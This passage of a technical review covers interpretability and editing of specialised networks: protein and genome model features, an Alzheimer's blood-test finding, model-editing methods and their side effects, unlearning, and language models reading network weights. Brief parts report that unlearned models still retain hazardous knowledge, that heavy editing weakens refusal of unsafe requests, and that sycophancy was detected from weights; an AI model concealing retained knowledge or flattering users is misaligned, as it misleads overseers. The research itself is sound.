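Like a successful probe, a match between patterns found in a model and known biology doesn't show that the model relies on those patterns. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of models for interpreting genetic variants, gives this warning about attention. In some protein models, up to 63% of strong attention connections link amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that earlier studies of this kind hadn't established a causal link.

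Steering can test a reading of a feature. Simon and Zou did this with collagen, a protein in which every third amino acid is glycine. They gave ESM-2 a short sequence with one visible glycine and a hidden amino acid three places later. When they raised three features that normally respond to this repeating pattern, only at the visible glycine, the predicted probability of glycine at the hidden position also rose. Three other features, which respond to any glycine, affected only the position where the researchers raised them. This comparison is convincing evidence that the repeating-pattern features carry information about spacing.

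Simon and Zou chose the example because its outcome is easy to measure. For a feature such as "binding site", it isn't obvious what the model should predict after steering. Goodfire reported only early signs of success in steering Evo 2 and found it considerably harder than steering a language model.

Steering also tests only what a model predicts. In *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns*, researchers raised the predicted activity of enzymes by changing features while a model generated the enzymes. To confirm that the features track real activity, a laboratory would have to make steered and unsteered enzymes and measure the activity of both. Adams and colleagues call experimental tests of their unexplained features a key next step.

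### From a feature to a blood test for Alzheimer's disease

The most complete example of using a feature to reach a claim about the world comes from Goodfire and the company Prima Mente, who studied Prima Mente's DNA model Pleiades, which has 7 billion weights. Pleiades reads fragments of DNA that circulate in the blood, along with their methyl groups, which are small chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente had trained a classifier on the model's activations to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with it.

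In Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, the researchers first trained probes, which could read both methylation and fragment length from the activations. To find out which of these the classifier used, they trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated each feature's contribution from how steeply the classifier's output changed with it. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. This surprised the team because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's disease to methylation.

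They then tested fragment length directly, without Pleiades. They computed seven measures of length, such as the average and the share of unusually short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. With only 81 people, many candidates would separate patients from healthy people by chance, so the team repeated the selection on 100 random resamples of the data. They kept the 11 candidates chosen in at least 90 of the resamples and combined them in a simple formula.

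Finally, they tested the formula on 25 people from a different study, who differed from the first group in age and method of diagnosis. They did the same with formulas based on methylation and on the cell types the DNA came from. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Measures used | AUROC in the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
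|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The interval for fragment length lies above 0.5, so the signal probably carries over to new people. Its advantage over methylation is less certain because the intervals overlap widely. The combined formula scored 0.51 on a Parkinson's disease dataset, which suggests it doesn't simply detect any disease of the nervous system.

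The result in the 25 people would stand even if the autoencoder's features were unfaithful and the team had tried fragment length because of a mistaken reading of Pleiades. But it doesn't prove that Pleiades relies on fragment length. The evidence for that is the estimated contributions of the features. A more direct test would be to give the classifier samples in which patients and healthy people had the same mix of fragment lengths, and see whether its accuracy fell.

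The test also did not establish a cause. Fragment length may reflect the disease or another difference between the groups, such as how clinics handled the blood. Goodfire acknowledges both possibilities and says that tests on larger groups are under way. Its *Life Sciences* page makes a bolder claim, calling the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering such a model. On the published evidence, the result is a promising hypothesis supported by one small independent test.

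### Features from networks that have learned nothing

An explanation can look sensible without depending on anything the model learned. A well-known example is the saliency map, which is meant to highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones and found that some popular kinds of saliency map barely changed. Those maps mostly traced edges in the image, which don't depend on what the network has learned.

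Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same check on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the activations of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, using both the trained models and versions with randomised weights. A language model then described a sample of features and tried to pick out the tokens on which each feature fired from its description. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell almost to chance only in a control where each token got a new random vector each time it appeared.

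Random networks can produce describable features because they preserve much of the structure of their input. For example, a feature that fires only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe and can appear without training. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread over different tokens. They found that features became less tied to single tokens in the later layers of trained models, but stayed tied to one or a few in random models.

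The protein results hold up better. When Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and repeated their analysis, no feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept, though hundreds matched individual amino acids. A likely reason is that a single word has a meaning, while any one of the 20 amino acids gives little information about a protein's function. A random network can therefore pass a test based on descriptions of text more easily than a test based on binding sites. Biology's annotation databases, despite their gaps, are an advantage in this respect.

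Probes need the same control. Lindsey and colleagues trained probes to tell viral DNA from bacterial DNA using the activations of several genome models. The probe for Nucleotide Transformer scored 0.951 when the model had its trained weights and 0.583 when it had random ones, on the same scale from −1 to 1. The trained score alone would greatly exaggerate what the model had learned. They also shuffled the letters within each sequence, which keeps the proportions of the letters but changes their order. Scores fell to between 0 and 0.13, so the models weren't relying mainly on those proportions.

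### Planting the answer in advance

Researchers can use a random network to identify features that were never learned, but to measure how many learned features an autoencoder missed, they need data whose true features they already know. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made such data by adding up random directions, each standing for a feature. Each artificial activation had 100 numbers and contained, on average, 20 of 3,200 planted features. They then trained four autoencoder designs, each with 3,200 entries, and counted how many planted features the autoencoders recovered.

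When all features were equally common, a design called TopK found 99.9% of them. The other three designs found almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. The researchers then made some features far rarer than others, as they are in real models. The most common feature appeared in about 6% of the samples and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. Nearly all the features they recovered were common ones.

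This matters for discovery because a motif that occurs in only a few protein families would be a rare feature. It also affects how to read the studies above. Adams and colleagues used TopK, but the autoencoders for Evo 2 and Pleiades used BatchTopK, one of the three weaker designs, and Migliorini and colleagues combined elements of two of them. The percentages may not apply to real models, since real features probably aren't random directions that occur independently of one another. Networks with a known algorithm, such as the transformers that Sun and Toneva built by hand, offer a more realistic test because they also contain a computation to recover, but nobody has an equivalent for protein folding.

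Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on real language models while holding part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for the quality of their descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact without disturbing others. The rest of the autoencoder can still learn to use random directions, so a successful intervention on a feature doesn't prove that the autoencoder has found a direction the model itself uses. Anyone who steers a protein or genome model could run the same comparison by checking whether features from a partly random autoencoder work just as well.

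## Can weights be edited by formula without side effects?

Steering changes a model only while someone is adding a vector to its activations, so a permanent repair has to change the weights. The best-studied formula for this comes from research on language models, where the aim is usually to replace one fact with another. In this approach, called locate-then-edit, researchers look for the layer that supplies the fact and then calculate a change to its weights. The formula doesn't depend on language. David Bau and colleagues proposed an early version in 2020 for networks that generate images, and others have since applied the idea to image classifiers.

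### A layer as a lookup table

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a single weight matrix, W. Each layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons, whose activations on a given token Meng and colleagues call a key, k. The block multiplies the key by W to produce a value, Wk, which it adds to the residual stream. Each column of W is the fixed vector that one neuron writes. In a sentence about the Space Needle, the key at the last token of the name identifies the tower, and the value carries information about it, such as its location in Seattle.

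To make a model output "Paris" as the Space Needle's location, ROME uses a new matrix W' that maps the key k to a value v leading to that answer. Many matrices would do this, so ROME uses the one that changes the outputs for other keys least.

The edit has to add the missing part of the output, v − Wk, when the input is k. For any other input x, it adds some fraction r(x) of the same vector:

W'x = Wx + r(x)·(v − Wk)

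The fraction must be 1 when x is k. For the existing keys it should be as close to 0 as possible, because W already gives the right output for them. Making the sum of r(x)² over those keys as small as possible is an ordinary least-squares problem, with the solution

r(x) = (C⁻¹k)·x / (C⁻¹k)·k

The matrix C summarises the existing keys by recording how strongly each pair of neurons tends to be active together. Dividing by (C⁻¹k)·k makes the fraction exactly 1 for k. Written as one change to the matrix, this is

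W' = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The added part has rank one, so it responds to a single direction in the input and changes the output along a single direction. Nobody has a list of all the keys a model uses, so ROME estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

### How an edit spills over

A case with two neurons can be worked through by hand. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged. Let C also be the identity, as it is when the existing keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The edit should map the key (1, 0) to the value (0, 1), so the missing part of the output is (−1, 1), and r(x) is the first number of x.

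| Input | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit changes the output for (1, 0) as intended and doesn't affect the output for (0, 1), because the two keys are orthogonal. But (0.6, 0.8) has a dot product of 0.6 with the edited key, so its output unintentionally shifts by 60% of the change.

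A better C can't always remove this damage and may only move it to other keys. Suppose that (0.6, 0.8) appeared nine times among the existing keys, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each. The formula then gives (0.6, 0.8) only 9% of the change, so its output becomes (0.51, 0.89), close to the original. But (0, 1) receives −64% of the change, and its output moves from (0, 1) to (0.64, 0.36). The formula keeps the outputs for common keys stable by allowing larger changes to the outputs for rare ones. In a model that scores patients, the rare keys might belong to people with an unusual condition.

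### What ROME achieved on single facts

Meng and colleagues used a form of patching they call causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. They gave GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, 1,000 factual prompts that it completed correctly. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring them at the last token of the name, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. Blocks of neurons contributed much more at that token than attention did.

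ROME computes the key by averaging the neurons' activations at the end of the name across texts that open with different random words. It finds the value by gradient descent, searching for a vector that makes the model give the new answer without changing how it completes "The Space Needle is a". ROME therefore still uses a training method, but only to adjust this one vector, and the formula then sets the weights.

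The team tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection they built of 21,919 false statements to insert. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and on 96.4% of rephrased prompts. To measure specificity, they used prompts about neighbours, other subjects for which the old answer should stay true, such as other landmarks in Seattle. The true answer was more probable than the new one on 75.4% of these prompts, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary finetuning of one layer matched ROME on the edited prompts but left only 40.4% of the neighbour prompts correct.

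These tests compare only two answers, so an edit can pass even if the model would write neither. The edits also work in only one direction. Changing what the model writes after "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit.

### Thousands of edits

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and the side effects add up. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), by largely the same researchers, found that ROME began to degrade at 32 edits. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, ROME's three scores were all close to 50%, the score expected from guessing randomly between the two answers.

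Their replacement, MEMIT, calculates all the edits together and spreads them over several layers, six in the case of GPT-J. It also minimises the total squared error over old and new associations, rather than requiring each key to produce its new value exactly. In the two-neuron example, the old and new outputs for (1, 0) would count equally, so the result would be halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5). The spillover onto (0.6, 0.8) would also halve. After 10,000 edits in one batch, MEMIT scored 98.9% on the edited prompts, 88.6% on rephrased ones and 73.7% on neighbours, down from 83.5% before editing.

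Users find a deployed model's errors over months, so they can't correct them all in one batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT one fact at a time and found that the neighbour score fell continuously as edits accumulated.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to rule out such damage mathematically in *AlphaEdit*. They collected keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and found the null space of these keys, meaning the directions that none of them uses. AlphaEdit makes each edit depend only on a key's components in those directions. For example, suppose that each key has three numbers and that the third is 0 in every protected key. An edit to the key (0.6, 0, 0.8) can then set r(x) to the third number divided by 0.8. This makes r(x) equal 1 for the edited key and 0 for every protected key, so the protected outputs stay the same however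 much the edited output changes.

The guarantee is harder to use when the edited key has only a small component in the null space. For the key (0.99, 0, 0.14), the edit must divide the intended change by 0.14, so an unprotected input whose third number is 0.5 would receive more than three times that change. AlphaEdit penalises large changes, which limits this damage but can leave the edit incomplete.

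Fang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, after 2,000 edits in successive batches:

| Method | New answer preferred | Same, rephrased | Neighbours still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit was clearly the best, but its neighbour score still fell by more than 20 points despite the proof. The proof covers only the protected keys, and neighbours are difficult because they resemble the edited subject. The null space is also approximate, because real keys have a small component in almost every direction and the method treats barely used directions as empty. MEMIT's weak result depended on the model, since it scored 98.6% on the edited prompts with GPT-J in the same test.

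Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these three scores and then continued to 10,000 edits. Performance stayed stable up to 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000, probably because the null space has limited room and each batch must also avoid disturbing the earlier ones. Heavy editing also made models worse at general language tasks and at refusing unsafe requests. AlphaEdit's advantage carried over unevenly to newer model families, some of which arrange their weights differently from the models it was built for.

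Suresh and Hariharan could not reproduce AlphaEdit's score for consistency, which measures whether text the model writes freely agrees with the edits. The original report gave 32.4 for Llama 3, and they obtained 3.4. The unedited model's score also differed, at 24.1 in the original and 3.6 in the replication, so much of the gap probably comes from how the two teams calculated the score.

### Tests that helped the editors

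Most of these results rely on tests that can overstate how well edits work. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct wrong answers from language models, making each edit to a fresh copy of the model. The edits succeeded about 96% of the time on the usual tests. When Llama 2 answered the questions as it would for a user, the average success rate was 38.5%.

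One cause was teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the tester gives the model the question and the correct answer together, and the model predicts every token of the answer in a single pass. Suppose the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model's first word would be "Albert". The test still supplies "Wilhelm" before the model predicts the second word, and "Wilhelm Conrad" before the third. The model could get two of the three words right, although a user would have received an answer beginning with "Albert".

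The usual tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. With ROME on Llama 3, a judge accepted 95.4% of answers cut off in this way, but only 47.8% when the output ran until the model ended it. Edited models often gave the right name and then kept repeating it or added something false.

Success also fell sharply on the older test sets under realistic scoring, so the new questions were not the main problem. Success varied widely between methods, with an average of 38.5%. A constrained form of finetuning did best at 61.1%, while ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%. Two methods that store edits in added modules pulled the average down with 1.2% and 21.6%.

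Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits in a row to the same model. Average success across methods and models fell to about 9%. Models edited with ROME or MEMIT answered almost none of the edited questions correctly and hardly any unrelated ones, while the finetuning method still reached 40.5%. MEMIT works best with large batches, so editing one fact at a time puts it at a disadvantage. But when the researchers varied the batch size on Llama 3, neither MEMIT nor finetuning reached 30% after 1,000 edits. They didn't test AlphaEdit. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses free generation as a core test because existing methods still often do well with teacher forcing and much worse without it.

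An image classifier gives one label at a time, so teacher forcing can't inflate its score. But each move a game-playing policy makes changes the next position. Testing an edited policy only on positions from recorded games can inflate its score as teacher forcing would, because the policy's own mistakes never lead it into unfamiliar positions.

### Changing a classifier's rule

In 2021, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues used the key-value idea to rewrite rules in image classifiers. A classifier may recognise vehicles on roads but not on snow. The researchers replaced the road in a photograph with snow. They used a layer's activations on the snowy patch as the key and its output for the original road as the value. The edit made the network treat snow as it had treated road, which also helped it recognise vehicles that were not in the example. They used the same method on a classifier that mistook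 household objects for iPods when the objects had a handwritten "iPod" label stuck on them.

This kind of edit uses a single example to change a general rule rather than one answer, so its side effects are harder to foresee. If the classifier used snow to recognise ski slopes, the edit might remove that clue too.

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, started from features instead of examples. Flovik trained a sparse autoencoder on the last activations of ResNet-18, a network that sorted photographs into ten classes, and found that most classes had one dominant feature. To weaken or strengthen a feature permanently, SALVE rescales each weight w of the final layer:

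new w = w · max(0, 1 ± α|c|)

Here c is the feature's contribution to the activation that the weight multiplies, and α sets the strength of the edit. A minus sign weakens the feature and a plus sign strengthens it. If c is 0.5, weakening the feature halves the weight when α is 1 and sets it to zero when α is 2.

Suppressing the "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero with little effect on the other classes. This is an easy test, since a developer who only wanted to disable that class could delete its output. A version of ROME adapted to images did about as well. Flovik learned more from a feature for towers, which responded to both churches and old column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it made the network worse at recognising petrol pumps but hardly affected its accuracy on churches, probably because churches have other distinctive features, such as stained glass. It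 also unexpectedly improved accuracy on chainsaws slightly. With 100 classes, more of them shared features and the side effects grew.

SALVE edits only the final layer, where features are close to the classes that people named. Earlier layers, or a network that outputs movements instead of labels, may not have features that are as convenient to edit.

### Finding the pieces before changing them

ROME adds a rank-one piece to a weight matrix without identifying the pieces already there. Parameter decomposition is meant to split the existing weights into rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another. Decomposing a whole language model takes a lot of computing. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) therefore recovers only the pieces that a model uses on chosen inputs and leaves the other weights in one undivided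 remainder. During training, an adversary removes varying amounts of the remainder on the chosen inputs, so the pieces have to reproduce the output without it. On ordinary text the remainder stays in place, which discourages interference between the pieces and other behaviour.

Researchers tested the method on a toy network that has 100 known mechanisms, one for each input feature. When they chose three features, it recovered exactly the three matching mechanisms. They then applied it to a small language model with 85 million weights, using two conventional lines of Python that the model had memorised, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The decomposition found 248 pieces, including some used for only one of the two lines. Deleting the pieces specific to the endings "np" and "pd" stopped the model from predicting those endings and left its predictions on other text almost unchanged.

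The researchers also swapped the output directions of matching pieces but kept their input directions unchanged. The model then completed the first line with "pd" and the second with "np", as predicted. This is strong evidence for the explanation because the decomposition was never trained to make such swaps work. When they repeated the decomposition without ordinary text, the pieces still reproduced both lines, but deleting them badly damaged other behaviour.

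Larger targets are harder to isolate. In another small model, Vigouroux and Sharkey recovered 1,638 pieces that process CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. Many of these pieces also process other languages, so deleting them all would have removed more than CSS. They had to search by hand for pieces specific to CSS, such as one that handles indentation in CSS but not in Python. They also warn that a network may have spare mechanisms for the same task, and that two memorised endings are an easy target.

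Their method needs examples of the target behaviour but doesn't require naming the features involved. It could therefore plausibly work on a lander or a protein model, though they haven't tried it on either.

### Does a successful edit reveal where a fact was?

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as evidence of where the model stores facts. Causal tracing pointed to the middle layers, with an average peak at layer 15, and edits generalised best at layer 18. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing results fact by fact. A layer's tracing result barely predicted how well an edit there would work. The layer's position in the network predicted this far better, and the researchers could change facts by editing layers other than the ones where tracing located them.

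The layers of a transformer add their outputs to the same residual stream, so editing one layer can change a result that came from another. Suppose layer A contributes 3 to some quantity, layer B contributes 0, and an engineer wants a total of 5. Adding 2 to either layer's contribution works, so a successful edit to B doesn't mean that the original 3 came from there. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

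Shone and Dunlap found that facts are readable but spread over many neurons, which suggests that a fact often has no single location in the model. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on their work, reports that for 15 of 18 facts, the researchers had to change between 44 and 273 of about 460,000 neurons before the model got the fact wrong. When they intervened on the neurons that help identify Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer.

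Hase's result is compatible with Shone and Dunlap's. An engineer can give a model a new answer by adding a strong enough contribution at one layer, without removing the old contributions. Removing the old answer requires dealing with all of its sources, and the model may then replace it with another plausible guess.

### Hidden or removed

Unlearning means changing a model to remove some knowledge or ability. Most methods train the model further instead of applying a formula, but the results need the same scrutiny as any other edit.

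The two-neuron network for |x| shows why. Deleting its second neuron, as in the earlier repair, removes its ability to handle negative numbers. Another way to get the same outputs is to keep both neurons and add a third that cancels the second:

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(−x)

The two edited networks give the same output for every input, so testing their outputs cannot distinguish them. But the second network still has the old ability, which returns if later training weakens the third neuron.

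Shone and Dunlap concluded that most unlearning methods seem to hide knowledge rather than remove it. They studied public language models that others had trained to forget hazardous material. Multiple-choice tests had suggested that some of these models were only guessing, so the researchers instead compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the possible answers. According to 新智元, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they could answer before the unlearning. Blocking a dangerous answer is useful, but a low test score doesn't show that the model has lost the knowledge.

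Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, also looked inside models after unlearning, because simple finetuning can accidentally bring back erased concepts. This matters for any specialised model that its owner keeps updating. A hospital might edit its risk model to ignore a misleading measurement, retrain it on the next year's patient data, and restore the model's reliance on that measurement without noticing.

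*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studies three common unlearning methods in a small two-layer network where researchers can identify the neurons that detect each concept and the neurons that suppress false alarms. After unlearning, they can check the weights for the detectors instead of relying on the output. The owner of an ordinary specialised model would first have to work out which neurons are the detectors.

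## Can a language model tell what a small network does from its weights?

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and two colleagues, all at MIT, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as text and asked what each network had learned to do. They also asked Astra to repair networks and to write new ones. They called these tasks weight-space programming because the language model works on the weights by reasoning about them, without a training procedure.

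Their best-known test used four policies, networks that map what a player observes to an action. The researchers had used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard trial-and-error learning method, to train each one to play a simplified Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man or Freeway on a 10 × 10 grid. Each prompt contained 17,253 weights. Astra could not run the network or write code, and it had no list of games to choose from. It named all four games correctly and gave 99% confidence for Breakout.

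Takehi and colleagues used some controls, such as a network with shuffled weights, but they ran most of their tests only one to four times and didn't state their grading rules. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Kundu trained new networks, wrote the grading rules before each experiment, and made three to five attempts on most networks. Kundu also included untrained networks to catch answers based only on expectation, and Claude recognised all ten as untrained.

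| Question | GPT-6 Astra, original study | Claude Opus 5.5, replication |
|---|---|---|
| Which game does the policy play? | 4 of 4 networks | 14 of 20 attempts |
| Which shape does the image generator draw? | 3 of 3 networks | 9 of 15 attempts |
| In which language was the training text? | 6 of 6 attempts | 5 of 15 attempts |
| Which attention heads copy earlier text? | Exact in 3 of 3 models | Main head found in 15 of 15 attempts |
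| Which of two models is sycophantic, from weights alone? | 0 of 4 attempts | 6 of 6 attempts |
| The same, with attention patterns | 3 of 3 pairs | 6 of 6 attempts |

The two columns don't rank the language models, because nearly all the networks and some of the rules were different.

### Large rows and remembered maps

Kundu's four game policies played Atari games from the console's memory instead of from a picture. The memory has 128 bytes, which hold such things as the position of the ball. In the printed weights, each line of the first layer lists all the weights that leave one byte. The length of that row,

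√(w₁² + w₂² + …)

is a rough measure of how much the network draws on the byte. A row of (3, −4) has length 5, and a row of (0.1, −0.2) has length 0.22.

Claude picked out the large rows by reading the numbers, and its choices almost exactly matched the row lengths that Kundu calculated separately. In the Breakout network, the rows for bytes 99 and 101 were among the largest. Claude remembered from published maps of Atari memory that Breakout stores the ball's horizontal and vertical position in those bytes. Of Claude's 30 answers in this test, 18 referred to such maps. Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road, was recognisable from the output layer because every action that included moving up had a positive bias (a constant added to the action's score).

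Claude was right in all five attempts for Pong and Freeway, in four of five for Breakout, and in none for Ms. Pac-Man. It found eight prominent rows in the Ms. Pac-Man network too, but they didn't match any map it remembered. Kundu concludes that Claude finds the important bytes by reading the weights but names them from memory. Claude's confidence averaged 0.71 on correct answers and 0.23 on wrong ones, which would have given a user some warning of the errors.

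Kundu also showed Claude copies of the networks with their hidden neurons reordered, and Claude named the game in six of eight attempts. Kundu admits that this control is less demanding than it looks. Reordering the neurons shuffles the numbers within each row but doesn't change the row's length, so anyone who relies on row length should give the same answer.

The networks in the original study are even easier to read this way. Their input is five copies of the grid, which the prompt labels "agent", "moving objects", "reward targets", "obstacles" and "previous frame". That makes 500 inputs, each connected to 32 neurons, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights are tied to a known square and a known kind of object. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) calculated the row lengths in three lines of Python and drew them as heatmaps. Breakout's paddle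 shows up as a horizontal line at the bottom, and Pac-Man's maze is plainly visible. Goedecke grants that doing this arithmetic without a calculator is superhuman, but argues that a good human researcher could do everything in the original study.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, explain why the pictures are so clear. In ordinary gradient training, each step changes a first-layer weight by

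−(learning rate) · (error signal at the neuron) · (input)

If the paddle never visits a square, the input for that square is always 0, and its weights keep their small random starting values. The heatmap is therefore close to a record of where objects appeared during training, and doesn't show how the network responds to them.

Astra and Claude still have to work out the picture from the numbers. When Goworek and colleagues gave them the original four networks, each model named the game in 12 of 12 attempts, but both fell to chance when the weights within each matrix were shuffled. Astra showed the same skill in *What Did Astra See?* (Eam and Skye, 2026), where it was given a picture of a playing card as a list of colour values, without the width or height, and correctly guessed the jack of spades.

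A much smaller model can sometimes do this too. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, ran the original prompts on an open model that fits on a laptop. It recognised Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, taking 46 to 65 minutes for each. Goworek and colleagues later gave the same model 33 attempts at each game, and it was right in 50 of 132, compared with 17 of 116 on shuffled weights. So its answers draw on some information in the weights, but Willison was lucky, because at the rates Goworek and colleagues measured, three correct answers in a row for those games would occur only about 5% of the time.

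### Layout without rules

Someone who wants to repair or trust a policy needs to know more than where things are on the board. Goworek and colleagues tested this by training policies on three new games with the same grid and labels. In Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to a mole and then hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. In another game, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship and dodges its bullets. In the third, the player is stuck on the middle row, and the "up" and "down" actions fire shots.

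Astra recovered the layout every time. An early Whac-A-Mole network had learned to use only six of the nine holes, and Astra identified exactly those six. But it incorrectly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, and the hitting action as one the player avoids. It identified the asteroid game as Frogger in all three attempts and never recognized that the spaceship fires the bullets.

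Astra did better in one of its three attempts at the shooting game. It noticed that the player never leaves its row, yet "up" and "down" have strong, specialised weights, and inferred that these actions must do something other than move the player. It proposed, with 64% confidence, that they fire at targets above and below. It missed this in the other two attempts. Astra can therefore work out a rule from the weights, but far less reliably than it can read a layout.

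### The padded control problems

The most instructive failure in Kundu's study came from four textbook control problems: balancing a pole (CartPole), swinging up a jointed pendulum (Acrobot), driving a weak car out of a valley (MountainCar) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). The language model could have identified each task from its number of inputs and actions, so Kundu added dummy inputs and spare actions to give all four networks the same shape.

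The networks had 8 inputs and 4 actions, the same as LunarLander, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. All seven attempts on the real LunarLander network were correct, but only because Claude gave that answer almost every time. Its confidence in the wrong answers averaged about 0.82. Claude also noticed contrary evidence and explained it away. In the CartPole network, the spare actions did the same thing as the real ones, so the output scores came in matching pairs, which Claude interpreted as the lander's two side engines.

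Kundu tried again with 10 inputs and 5 actions, chosen to match none of the classic control problems. These numbers turned out to match an agent in a less famous multi-agent benchmark, and Claude incorrectly named that benchmark in 21 of 28 attempts. In the other seven, it noticed that some inputs were unused or padded, and it answered correctly each time.

Claude's evidence was sound. An unused input is always 0, so training never changes its weights. In one attempt on Acrobot, Claude reasoned that the rows of weights for unused inputs should still be at exact right angles to one another, as they were before training. It counted six inputs whose weights had changed, and Acrobot has six inputs. With the earlier padding, it had twice identified MountainCar from an input whose weights reached 17, when no other input had weights above 0.8. It concluded that this input must have a tiny range.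 The car's velocity never exceeds 0.07, and 17 × 0.07 is about 1.2, an ordinary size for a signal inside a network.

Every padded network contained the information, but Claude usually stopped before using it. Its correct answers to the second version took 5,600 to 28,800 output tokens, compared with about 2,000 for the wrong ones. When it saw a familiar shape, it answered quickly and seldom checked whether the weights fitted.

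### A frog in a satellite picture

Familiar data can mislead a reader just as a familiar shape can. Kundu trained three small diffusion models, one to draw circles, one squares and one triangles. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. The images have 256 pixels, so each neuron in the last hidden layer has 256 output weights, which form a small picture of what that neuron adds. Claude recognised the squares in four of five attempts, and the triangles also in four of five. On the circle network, it described handwritten digits in all seven attempts, two of which were on reordered copies. The table lists nine successes, but one of them is a description of a digit that passed the grading rule because it included the word "ring".

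Claude seems to have answered from prior knowledge here. It saw the curved edges, and once described a ring of varying size, but it associated small grey images with a famous collection of handwritten digits. It did better on the original study's diffusion models, naming the shape in 8 of 9 attempts, according to Goworek and colleagues.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tried to distinguish reading a network's weights from relying on memory. Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights and gave them to Claude Opus 5.5 without tools or class names. Claude recognised the networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes. In the dataset's usual class order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals, and the signs of the last layer's weights separate the two groups.

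Ahmed then moved the vehicle classes to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. The network classified photographs as accurately as before, and Claude found the vehicle group at its new positions. But Claude named the outputs as if they were still in the usual order, and it misidentified all nine pairs of classes it interpreted. For example, it identified automobile and truck as deer and horse.

Claude wrongly decided that a classifier of satellite images classified animals. It then correctly found a feature that responds to dark green and favours output 4, but called that output "frog" when it was "trees". The classifier was 99.57% accurate, so poor training can't explain the mistake. Claude also mistook three networks trained on photographs of fast food for CIFAR-10 networks, and Japanese characters for handwritten digits.

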